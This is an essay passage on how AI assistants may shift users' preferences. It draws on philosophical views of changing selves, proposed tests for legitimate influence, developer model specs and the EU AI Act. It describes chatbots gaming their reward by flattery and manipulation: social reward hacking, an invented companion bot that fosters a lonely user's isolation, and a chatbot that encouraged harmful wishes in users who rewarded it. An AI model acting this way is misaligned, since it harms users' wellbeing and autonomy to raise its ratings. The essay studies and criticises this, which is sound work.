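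Written text is harder to interpret because a model may have produced the words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that authors used a language model on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) found that AI-assisted papers from outside the United States moved closer to American scientific English, by 0.15% in 2023 and 0.4% in 2024. Both results could occur even if the way authors write without AI had not changed.

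Most of this evidence concerns style. The final task in the picture experiment comes closest to measuring preferences. People chose directly between the two words and picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. This is strictly a preference, but a trivial one, and nobody has shown that people who pick up ChatGPT's vocabulary also want different things from an assistant. The influence can also reverse. After "delve" became widely known as a sign of AI writing, its use in science and technology podcasts fell to 15% below the expected level.

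A change in taste for style would still matter for training, because the two answers that raters compare often differ mainly in tone or length. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* also reviews evidence that models overuse these words because they learn from human feedback. If so, the tastes of a few raters have spread through a model into the speech of people who never rated anything. The loop would be complete if those people favoured the same words when they later became raters, but researchers have not yet tested this.

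### Measuring AI's influence on later preference data

Each new preference dataset comes from people who have had longer to get used to earlier models. Yet *The Lock-in Hypothesis* points out that developers train models as if human preferences were a source of truth independent of the models. Yakura and colleagues argue that human language is no longer independent of the models either.

To measure the influence, a developer would need dated, repeated judgements from the same people and a record of how much each of them used AI. In this invented example, the figures are the share who prefer the more reassuring answer:

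| | 2026 | 2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequent AI users** | 50% | 62% | +12 points |
| **People who hardly use AI** | 46% | 51% | +5 points |

The second group shows roughly how much preferences would have changed anyway, which leaves 7 points that AI use may explain. Comparing the two groups only in 2028 would give 11 points and wrongly include the difference that already existed in 2026.

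The 7-point estimate could still be too high or too low. It is too high if frequent users would have changed faster anyway, for example because they are younger. It is too low if AI caused some of the 5 points among people who hardly use it, which may have happened because they hear its phrases and advice from friends and colleagues. Such people will become harder to find as AI use spreads, which is a reason to record their preferences soon.

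A company could avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning users to one of two assistants for several months, then asking both groups to judge the same answers, written by neither assistant. A difference between the groups would show that the assistants had influenced what people want from AI. The experiment would not detect any influence the two assistants shared. Detecting that would require a comparison with people who have had little exposure to AI, or with judgements made before AI became widespread.

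Some such judgements already exist in HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected before ChatGPT's release. Its records have no dates, but all of them come from before most people had used a chatbot. Researchers could ask new raters to judge the same pairs and record how much each rater uses AI. The original raters were different people, so a different verdict wouldn't show that anyone had changed their mind. But if frequent AI users disagreed with the old verdicts much more than non-users did, developers would have reason to suspect that AI use was part of the cause.

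## Which of a person's preferences should count

A complete record of how and why Alice's preferences changed would not settle whether her assistant should order the fast food. Philosophers have long studied a version of this problem in which a person decides alone, knowing that their wants have changed or will change. Their answers also apply to an assistant, though its case is more complicated because it may have caused the change.

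### Acting on present preferences

The simplest rule is to act on what the person wants now. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) defends this rule for desires that rest on values or ideals. Parfit borrows Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values risk and strong emotions but expects that in twenty years he will value security and status. If his future values counted as much as his present ones, he would have to consider, before signing a petition, whether it would embarrass him in middle age. He would also give ideals he now thinks worthless the same weight as ideals he thinks justified, which Parfit calls clearly irrational.

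People who expect their values to change, for better or worse, still rely on what they now believe about which values are better. Someone who can predict a particular change of mind, and believes the later view will be better justified, has in effect already changed their mind. Someone who expects their judgment to get worse should trust their earlier values. Parfit observes, for example, that many poets choose worse and worse poems for successive editions of their selected works.

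Mere tastes are different. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018), a man can pay £50 now for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the rides today but probably won't enjoy them then, so acting on his present taste would waste the money. In a 2017 draft of the book, Pettigrew recalls a brother who refused to learn to like broccoli because he would then eat it, and he hated it.

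The rule also has trouble with some values, as another of Parfit's cases shows. A young Russian count, who is a socialist, signs a document that will give his inheritance to the peasants and that only his wife can cancel. Because he fears losing his ideals, he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel it. He later loses his ideals and asks. Parfit expects readers to agree that she should refuse, although people can normally release others from promises made to them. He explains this by saying that the older man is, in an ethically important sense, not the person she made the promise to.

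Alice's assistant is in much the same position as the count's wife. But if the count had changed his mind because the peasants had all found better land, keeping the promise would have helped nobody. Similarly, following Alice's first instruction would help nobody if her doctor had given her good news.

People can also ask for something that doesn't reflect what they value at that moment. Pettigrew imagines Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill still has his old values and that terror is interfering with his ability to act on them, although economists often treat temptation as a temporary change of preferences. Brenda finds God in front of a Michelangelo sculpture, when she believes she has many years to live. On the way home she is fatally injured, and she too asks for a priest. Pettigrew thinks her values really have changed.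 Since Bill and Brenda make the same request, an assistant would need to know how each came to make it to tell whether it reflects their values.

### Desires a person no longer has

If a person's present preferences aren't always decisive, perhaps their past ones should count too. Parfit sets aside desires that are conditional on their own persistence. For example, someone who wants to swim when the moon rises usually wants this only if they still feel like swimming then.

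Other desires don't depend on the person continuing to have them. Suppose that for fifty years Parfit's strongest desires are that Venice be saved and that he be one of its saviours, whether or not he goes on caring. He pays into a fund for the city. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring about Venice. If past desires count as much as present and future ones, and strong desires count for more the longer they last, the old ones could outweigh everything he will want in his few remaining years. It would then be irrational for him to stop paying, even though he will never want to pay again.

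One reply is that people can ignore a past desire if they have changed their mind about what is worth wanting, but this doesn't cover every case. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this whether or not he would later want something else. (Derek, in the formal models, has the same ambition.) Parfit lost the desire without deciding that poetry mattered less. Yet most people find it hard to believe that the older Parfit has a strong reason to write poems.

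Parfit argues against the theory that people should serve their own interests over a whole lifetime. If people's past desires don't count because they no longer have them, it is hard to explain why their future desires, which they don't have yet, must count in full. A developer who trains an assistant on users' future satisfaction and ignores their earlier instructions should likewise explain to them why future preferences count and past ones don't.

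Pettigrew thinks that past desires sometimes deserve weight because of what people gave up for them. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician and gave up time with friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and turned to particle physics. She got her university place partly because of her work on music, so Pettigrew finds it reasonable for her to give the old ambition some weight. Similarly, a student might consider the wishes of a grandmother who gave up her own interests for the student's education. If Alice is healthy now because of months of effort, her assistant has a similar reason not to dismiss her first instruction as out of date.

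### Deferring to later preferences

The argument for counting a person's later preferences is that they will be living with the result by then and will know what it is like. People often reason this way, for example when they go for a run because they expect to be glad they did.

In Pettigrew's counterexample, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. Whichever child she has, she will love that child and be glad she didn't have the other, so her later gladness gives her no reason to choose one option over the other. But it would be a terrible mistake to conclude that she may as well conceive now, because her present preference for a healthy child favors waiting.

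Sometimes later preferences cannot even agree on an answer. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who will wish they were unmarried if they marry and wish they were married if they don't. These invented ratings fit the description:

| | Rating of married life | Rating of unmarried life |
|---|---|---|
| **If they marry** | 6 | 8 |
| **If they stay unmarried** | 5 | 3 |

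Bykvist argues that what counts is how someone feels about a life while leading it, not how they would have felt about a life they never led. On this view, the person in the table should marry, because they would rate married life 6 while living it and unmarried life only 3. They will wish they hadn't married, but they will be more content than if they had stayed unmarried. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist warns that one can't simply say both that preferences determine what is better for someone and that desires determine what is good for them. The married person, for example, ranks unmarried life higher, although they would have rated it lower while living it.

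This standard is risky for an assistant to use on its own, because the Alice whose assistant has soothed her into eating badly rates her life highly while leading it. Adding up a person's satisfaction at each moment has another flaw, which the draft of Pettigrew's book illustrates with a novelist called Chinara. While she writes, she values only having finished a book, and once she finishes, she will no longer care about that. She never gets what she wants while she still wants it, so by this sum she shouldn't write the book. Pettigrew thinks writing it might be quite rational.

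### Giving every self some weight

Pettigrew's solution treats a person as something like a company whose members are that person's selves at different times. The present self makes the decisions on behalf of all of them. The reason, according to Pettigrew's summary in Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, is that present decisions affect future selves, which seems to create an obligation to consider their values, though one's own may count for a bit more. If option $a$ has a certain outcome, its value is

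$$V(a) = \alpha_1 U_1(a) + \alpha_2 U_2(a) + \dots + \alpha_n U_n(a)$$

$U_i(a)$ is how highly the self at time $i$ rates outcome $a$, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. When the outcome is uncertain, the person averages over the possible outcomes using their present beliefs about how likely each is.

Aneri has to choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. Her past and present selves rate police work at 2 and conservation at 6. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity and rate the work at 18. If she goes into conservation, her rating will stay at 6. The decision depends on how much weight her future police self gets:

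| Weight on the future police self | Value of joining the police | Value of conservation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.6 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.33 (equal weights) | 7.3 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 6 |

Above a quarter, she should join the police. As with Bob's invented scores, the result assumes that her selves use the same scale.

Giving equal weight to a person's selves at different times can reward people for giving in to oppression. Suppose a woman rates life under an oppressive government at 2, or at 3 if she campaigns for modest reforms. If she instead learns to approve of the oppression, her future self will rate it at 6. Across three selves, campaigning averages 3, while giving in averages about 3.3, because two selves rate it at 2 and the future self at 6. Pettigrew finds such conclusions monstrous in some cases and suggests that people may give more weight to selves whose values on the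 matter at hand are closer to the present self's, though they aren't rationally required to.

Weighting preferences by closeness to the present self can also give the wrong answer. Pettigrew's Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, though he knows he will want to keep the money when he retires. Weighting by closeness favours the donation. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, reverses the case. Fernanda wants to commit the money to quirky portraits but knows she will later prefer to give it to charity. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to the portraits.

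Burri thinks it is reasonable to give Fernanda's later self more weight because its preferences are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this, since it puts hardly any limits on the weights. But then nearly all the guidance comes from whatever sets the weights, and little from the formula.

Closeness is measured from the present self, so an assistant that changes a person also changes whose values count most. If six months of reassurance stop Alice worrying about her health, the weights shift from favouring her worried self to favouring her unworried one. The formula gives the same weights regardless of who caused the change.

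### Choosing a change you can't yet judge

All these calculations assume that people can predict how they will feel. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that sometimes they can't. Having a child, for example, may teach someone things they could not have learned any other way and change what they care about.

Paul, in *The Transformative Experience*, illustrates this with a person who has a single chance to become a vampire. These vampires drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals, and all the person's friends and relatives have become vampires and say it's the best thing ever. But they judge with vampire preferences, and a human can't know what being a vampire is like, so there seems to be no sensible number to assign to how good that life would be for the future self. Paul suggests that one might choose in order to discover what the new life is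 like, whatever it turns out to be.

Pettigrew replies that people can be uncertain about their future feelings, just as they can be about the weather. Someone who thinks they have a 70% chance of rating life as a vampire at 10 and a 30% chance of rating it at −5 can use the weighted average, 5.5. This requires good evidence about similar people, and Pettigrew accepts that sparse statistics don't justify such estimates. But even excellent evidence would show only how they will feel, not how much that feeling should count. Satisfied users of a companion chatbot are a bit like the vampires, because their reports may be accurate and still leave a newcomer unsure whether to want what those users want.

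Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) questions the idea that one self makes a single decision and another lives with it. People often work towards a value they only partly grasp. A student on a music course may sense that classical music is worth hearing, though she can't enjoy it yet. She keeps going partly for a good grade, but would be disappointed if a grade were all she got. Callard argues that the student can act rationally on a value she does not yet fully hold, provided she recognises that her grasp of it is incomplete.

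This offers a way to distinguish the music student from Alice. If Alice had asked for help in learning to enjoy vegetables, her earlier self would have supported her later taste for them. But she never set out to care less about her health. Aspiring to something doesn't make it worthwhile, though. A cult recruit may also sense something valuable ahead, work hard to appreciate it, and end up worse off.

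### When satisfaction rises because wants shrink

In Aesop's fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the story to ask why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a good society if those wants have adjusted to what people can get. Suppose a man wants ten things and has four of them. If he stops wanting the other six, the share of his wants that are satisfied rises from 40% to 100%, though he has gained nothing.

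Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. It happens without the person intending it, unlike the deliberate efforts of a Stoic to want less. It also differs from learning, since someone who has tasted the grapes and disliked them has a reason to stop wanting them. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the options improve, as when the fox wants the grapes again once they are within reach. (Strictly, the fox in the fable changes a belief about the grapes and may like sweet ones as much as ever.)

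The woman who learns to approve of oppression fits this pattern. The soothed Alice, who is more satisfied because she expects less of her health, may fit it too. A chatbot's ratings could rise in the same way if users stopped asking for things it does badly.

Critics object that it is paternalistic to give less weight to preferences that people formed by adapting to limited options. A deaf woman may say that she likes her life and doesn't want to hear. An outsider who attributes this to adaptation has replaced her judgement with a guess about what she would want in other circumstances. If developers widely discounted such preferences, the people with the fewest options would have the least say. Some of these people may also have adapted less than outsiders think, and may know that they have made the best of a bad set of choices.

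The objection is strongest against overriding what someone wants. Elster's point about reversal suggests a milder response: make an option the person had given up on available and see whether they want it again. An assistant can tell a user about such an option and still do what they ask. This works only if the option is actually available and the user can still regain an interest in it.

### Preferences that survive reflection

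Another answer is that only the preferences people would endorse on reflection should count. In a simple version, people's preferences about their own preferences override their other preferences. Someone who enjoys reality television and spy novels may wish they enjoyed Handel and Virginia Woolf instead, and an assistant could help them develop those tastes.

Pettigrew's draft gives two objections to relying on a person's preferences about their own preferences. First, these higher-order preferences can change too, often together with the ones they are about. A person may be content not to want children, then become a parent and be equally content to want them. Second, it isn't obvious that the higher-order preference should win a conflict. Someone who enjoys spy novels but wishes for more refined tastes could decide that the wish is just snobbery and give it up. The first objection also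 applies to AI influence, since months with an assistant could change both what a user wants and what they want to want.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) appeals instead to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. For example, if someone picks box A because they think it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, their volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. He designed the proposal for a very powerful AI that would act for all of humanity where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

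On this view, a change of mind counts only as further evidence of what the person would want if they knew more. If Alice relaxed her diet because her doctor gave her accurate news, a better-informed Alice would relax it too, so the assistant should order the food. If she relaxed it because the assistant misled her about the risks, a better-informed Alice would return to her diet, so the assistant should not order the food.

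The answer is less clear when the two selves disagree about values. The young count and the old one might know the same facts and still disagree about the land. A person could also reach different conclusions on reflection depending on which arguments they met first, so someone would have to choose the order. An ideally calm and knowledgeable Alice might see no point in comfort food because she never needs comfort, which makes her a poor judge of what the actual Alice should have on a bad day.

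Yudkowsky would have the AI handle disagreement cautiously, requiring more agreement the more narrowly it would steer the future. That makes sense for decisions about humanity, where the AI can often leave things alone. But Alice's assistant has to either order the food or not, and one of her selves will object either way. It would also be acting on its own prediction of a person who doesn't exist, which Alice can't check, so the objection about paternalism applies here too.

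### Whether preferences are the right standard

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues reject the assumption behind all these positions, that an AI should aim to satisfy some set of preferences. They argue that preferences are an incomplete summary of people's values and reasons, and that some values resist ranking on a single scale. They propose that an AI should meet standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should be able to agree on those standards.

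Alice's change of mind would then call for different responses from different systems. A grocery app could reasonably take her order without comment. A diet coach should probably ask what has changed and mention her earlier instruction before following the new one. Neither should soothe her to improve its ratings, even if every later version of Alice approved, because a good shop or coach doesn't do that. No one has to decide which Alice is the real one, although the coach still has to judge how hard to press her.

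Critics can answer that this moves the problem to the choice of standards. Companion chatbots are too new to have settled standards, and the standards of older roles have changed a great deal. For example, doctors once considered it good practice to withhold bad diagnoses from patients. The people who agree on the standards will also bring their own preferences, which AI systems may have influenced too.

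A defender of negotiated standards can reply that negotiators have to give each other reasons, which others can examine, while a user can give a thumbs-up without any reason. A public standard is also harder to shift unnoticed than what one person wants over six months of private conversation with an AI assistant. That protection would weaken if most of the people setting the standard had spent months talking to the same few assistants.

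## Criteria and rules for acceptable influence

A ban on all influence would stop an AI tutor from teaching and a health assistant from persuading people to quit smoking, so developers need a way to distinguish acceptable influence from unacceptable influence.

### How the change came about

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (Ammann, 2023) argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. On this account, even a change to a good value can be illegitimate. The essay series *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* develops the idea with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening to jazz. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercion to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender supplies a stream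 of videos about it, and is obsessed a few weeks later.

All three end up with the same taste, so any difference must lie in the process that produced it. Ammann suggests asking how far the person directed that process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel directed his and could have changed its course, while Elsa largely couldn't. Finley falls in between, because nobody coerced Finley but the recommender served the company's interests and may have encouraged compulsive watching. A developer could measure users' control by recording what they set out to do and how often those who try to change course succeed.

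Ammann's account faces a difficulty because people don't direct most ordinary changes in their preferences either. Children don't choose their upbringing, and adults pick up their friends' tastes without deciding to. Ammann presents the account as a starting point and wants to test it against parenting and education.

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) look at the whole relationship rather than a single change. They argue that when someone treats a system as a companion, the relationship affects both what the person wants and how the person judges the system. Socioaffective alignment means designing systems to account for this mutual influence. They call the corresponding failure "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues such as flattery to get longer conversations or better ratings in ways that harm the person's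 long-term well-being.

Kirk and colleagues judge human-AI relationships by how well they support three psychological needs. Competence is the experience of mastering things, which an assistant can undermine by doing everything for its user. Autonomy means making choices that are one's own. Relatedness is the feeling of belonging, which an AI companion may provide while displacing friends. A developer would have to track all three over months of real use. The needs can conflict, and Kirk and colleagues present these conflicts as open dilemmas, without a rule for trading one need against another.

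### Influence as a control problem

Kanwal and Tran's constructive alignment comes closest to something an engineer could build. Besides sorting preferences into layers, they extend the model by Carroll and colleagues by separating a person's beliefs from their preferences, and the system's actions from its designers' choices:

$$(x_{t+1},\theta_{t+1},b_{t+1})\sim P(\cdot\mid x_t,\theta_t,b_t,a_t,m_t)$$

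Here $x$ is the state of the world, $\theta$ is the person's preferences and $b$ is their beliefs. The system chooses an action $a$, such as a reassuring reply. Its designers choose the interaction structure $m$, which would include a memory feature or a notification at bedtime. Separating $a$ from $m$ lets researchers ask whether a chatbot's replies or its design caused someone to grow attached to it.

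The system tries to improve an estimate of the person's well-being, but Kanwal and Tran allow it to do so only within five constraints.

| Constraint | What a developer would measure |
|---|---|
| **Inner coherence** | How often the layers of a person's preferences favour different choices |
| **Reflective endorsement** | Whether the person, looking back, would rather things had gone differently |
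| **Bounded influence** | How far and how fast preferences move from where a default system would have left them |
| **Epistemic integrity** | Whether factual errors behind the person's preferences have grown |
| **Empowerment under uncertainty** | How much control the person keeps over their future when the system is unsure what they want |

Some of these criteria are easy to satisfy in the wrong way. Suppose Alice's cravings favour fast food 80% of the time and her values 20% of the time. An assistant could reduce this disagreement by weakening her cravings or by making her care less about her health, and either change could improve her inner coherence equally. Kanwal and Tran clearly have the first in mind, since in their example a goal gives way to a deeper commitment, but their formula measures only the amount of disagreement. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final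 reward objective, because the person judges at the end, when the system may already have changed them.

Bounded influence should stop both tricks. But as written, it compares average preferences under two policies. If a developer averaged over all users, a feed that moved half of them ten points left and half ten points right would appear to have no influence. Measuring the size of each person's shift before averaging would give the right answer of ten points.

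Epistemic integrity would rule out an assistant that misled Alice about the risks of her diet, but not one that made her care less about them without telling her anything false. Kanwal and Tran describe their five constraints as one possible set and do not specify measures or thresholds for them. They also propose that requirements should increase with a system's influence, so a spelling checker would need far less scrutiny than an AI companion.

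### Five tests and one lonely user

These proposals suggest five tests for whether a particular change in preferences is acceptable. An invented example shows how the tests differ. Tom, who has moved to a new city, first uses a chatbot for job applications and then talks to it most evenings. Its developer rewarded long conversations in training, and it has learned to tell him that it missed him. After six months he prefers it to his two oldest friends and has mostly stopped calling them. The experiments on AI companionship make the beginning of such a change plausible, though none followed anyone this far.

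| Test | Question for Tom | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval beforehand** | Would he have accepted this at the start? | No, he meant to stay in touch |
| **Approval afterwards** | Is he glad now? | Yes |
| **Approval when the method is disclosed** | Is he still glad once he knows why it says it missed him? | No, he feels tricked |
| **Responsiveness to reasons** | Would his preference change if the reasons for it did? | At night yes, at weekends no |
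| **Ease of reversal** | Could he go back? | He can delete the app, but his friends have stopped inviting him |

The great advantage of approval beforehand is that the chatbot could not have influenced Tom's answer. But it also rules out changes he would welcome only after experiencing them. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people underestimated both the AI and the human strangers they talked to, and people are poor judges of things they have never tried. A developer also can't ask in advance about every possible change.

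Judging influence by whether people approve of it afterwards lets them learn from experience, but a system that has completely won someone over will always get their approval. Sharma and colleagues faced this problem when writing rules for classifying Claude conversations. They did not count a changed view as distortion if the user had thought it over and felt that it authentically represented their values. This is a sensible way to separate moral learning from manipulation in a single transcript, but after six months with his chatbot, Tom might sincerely describe his new preference in the same way.

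The disclosure test can distinguish acceptable methods of influence from unacceptable ones. Tom may resent the chatbot saying "I missed you" but not mind its patience at two in the morning. Kirk and colleagues similarly want systems to help users recognise patterns in the relationship that they would reject if they knew about them. But telling people about an influence may not undo it. In the writing experiments, people who learned of the assistant's bias straight afterwards had changed their views as much as everyone else. Tom could therefore condemn the method and still keep the preference.

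Tom's preference at night responds to reasons. His friends are asleep then, and if one of them were up working late, he would call. At weekends his preference doesn't seem to respond to reasons, since he turns down lunch invitations and can't explain why. Asking whether a preference responds to reasons works better for opinions than for tastes, since nobody argued Daniel into liking jazz. A chatbot can also supply bad reasons. When researchers told GPT-4o to persuade people with facts, many of its claims were inaccurate.

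Tom can easily delete the app, but to fully reverse the change he would also have to rebuild the friendships, which may take years. Still, literacy is hard to reverse too, and few people regret learning to read. It is better to treat irreversibility as a reason for caution when the other tests disagree than as a fault in itself.

Requiring all five would be almost as strict as unambiguous desirability, which permits little besides doing nothing, while requiring only one would allow what happened to Tom. Disclosure and reversal are the most practical for a developer, because it can try them on current users without predicting what those users will become. The company could tell a random group of users how it trained the chatbot, offer another group a month's pause, and see what each group does next.

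### What developers promise

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company intends its models to behave. The original 2024 version, described in *Introducing the Model Spec*, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Under a 2025 revision, described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, models should help users make their own best decisions while "avoiding steering users with an agenda". The newer wording allows a model to change people's minds but restricts how it does so and for whose benefit.

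Other passages apply more directly to Tom. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits to optimising answers for users' benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Its models may adapt their tone to a user without being asked, but only an explicit instruction can override the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity, so that these don't drift unnoticed. Since October 2025, the spec has discouraged behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers.

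Tom's developer would probably have broken these commitments. But Tom would call his evenings with the chatbot beneficial, so the word "non-beneficial" has no definite meaning until OpenAI decides whose judgement counts and when to ask for it.

OpenAI partly measures compliance with its Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested models with 596 prompts on 225 clauses of the spec, an average of between two and three prompts per clause. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, which also graded the answers and might have favoured its own. The prompts are short, everyday conversations, though OpenAI plans to add longer ones. These tests can detect a flattering reply, but not dependence that grows over six months. They also can't verify a promise about what OpenAI optimises for, because that depends on the company's training process as well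 as on the models' answers.

Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that models will follow it either. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that developers should explain how they get models to follow their specifications and report how closely the models follow them.

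Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude combines several of the tests. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning, and it should treat it as a warning sign if it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while helping them find other sources of support.

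These rules fit Tom's case well, but the model has to apply the disclosure test to itself. A chatbot that flatters out of a habit acquired in training may have no hidden aim that it would be uncomfortable disclosing, so the test could miss the flattery. Sharma and colleagues' disempowerment rates are relevant evidence on Claude's behaviour, though they assessed each conversation separately.

Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its in-house models on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft aims to keep humans in meaningful control and will guide model development from 2027, so it is too early to measure compliance. If human control means being able to stop a system, it would not protect Tom. Kirk and colleagues describe users who grieved when companion services shut down, and some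 users may be unwilling to switch off a chatbot even if it doesn't resist. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among its capability thresholds, alongside offensive cyber operations. That approach is better suited to mass persuasion campaigns than to a case like Tom's, which concerns one man's friendships.

### What European law forbids

Developers can rewrite their own rules, but Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has been binding since February 2025. Its first prohibition covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the techniques materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The second prohibition covers systems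 that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The law concerns decisions and harm, so changing someone's preferences is not enough to break it. Tom would have to show that the chatbot's techniques led him to drop his friends, that he would not have done so otherwise, and that he suffered significant harm. The second prohibition probably wouldn't help him, because the European Commission, in its February 2025 guidelines, treats loneliness as something anyone can experience rather than as a specific social or economic situation.

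The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and lets people weigh accurate information for themselves. This distinction resembles the tests of disclosure and reasons. But the guidelines don't bind the courts. Article 5 also doesn't require companies to routinely measure how their systems change users, so an authority investigating Tom's case would need evidence that the company may never have collected.

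### Intent, scale and power

Phrases such as "with an agenda" and "purposefully manipulative" suggest that someone meant to influence the user, but a trained model may influence users without anyone intending it. Kirk and colleagues think social reward hacking may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it. Article 5 partly addresses this by covering techniques with a distorting effect as well as those with a distorting objective, and a provider need not have intended the harm.

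Investigators can also look for behaviour that changes when influence is rewarded. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot encouraged harmful wishes in the 2% of users who rewarded this and advised everyone else properly. Investigators can call this targeting without deciding whether the chatbot had intentions. The method misses influence that affects everyone alike, such as the spread of words that ChatGPT uses unusually often.

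Influence of that kind matters because small effects can add up. Suppose 1,000 human advisers have the same number of clients, and each adviser pushes all their clients two points on some issue in a random direction. The pushes mostly cancel, and the average opinion typically moves by about $2/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.06 points. If all the clients instead consult one assistant that pushes them two points in the same direction, the average moves by two points. Each person still moves only two points, so a limit on influence per person would not distinguish the two cases. Comparing averages would, although it failed for the polarising feed, so a regulator would need to measure both the influence on each person and the change in the average.

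The hardest objection concerns who sets the criteria. OpenAI says it doesn't want its models to obey or refuse based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But a company already makes some of these judgements when it chooses the defaults and decides which time spent with its models is beneficial. Kanwal and Tran concede that limiting change is inadequate when people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, and that intervention may be necessary. This exception would permit whoever decides which preferences are distorted in this way to change them.

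Even well-chosen criteria can narrow what people want. Ammann's essays describe "value collapse", in which an explicit measure draws attention away from whatever it leaves out, as grades can displace curiosity. A company that tried to protect friendship by counting the messages its users send to friends might end up with more messages but no closer friendships. Letting users set their own limits would give more people a say, but many never change a default setting, so the company would still be choosing for them.
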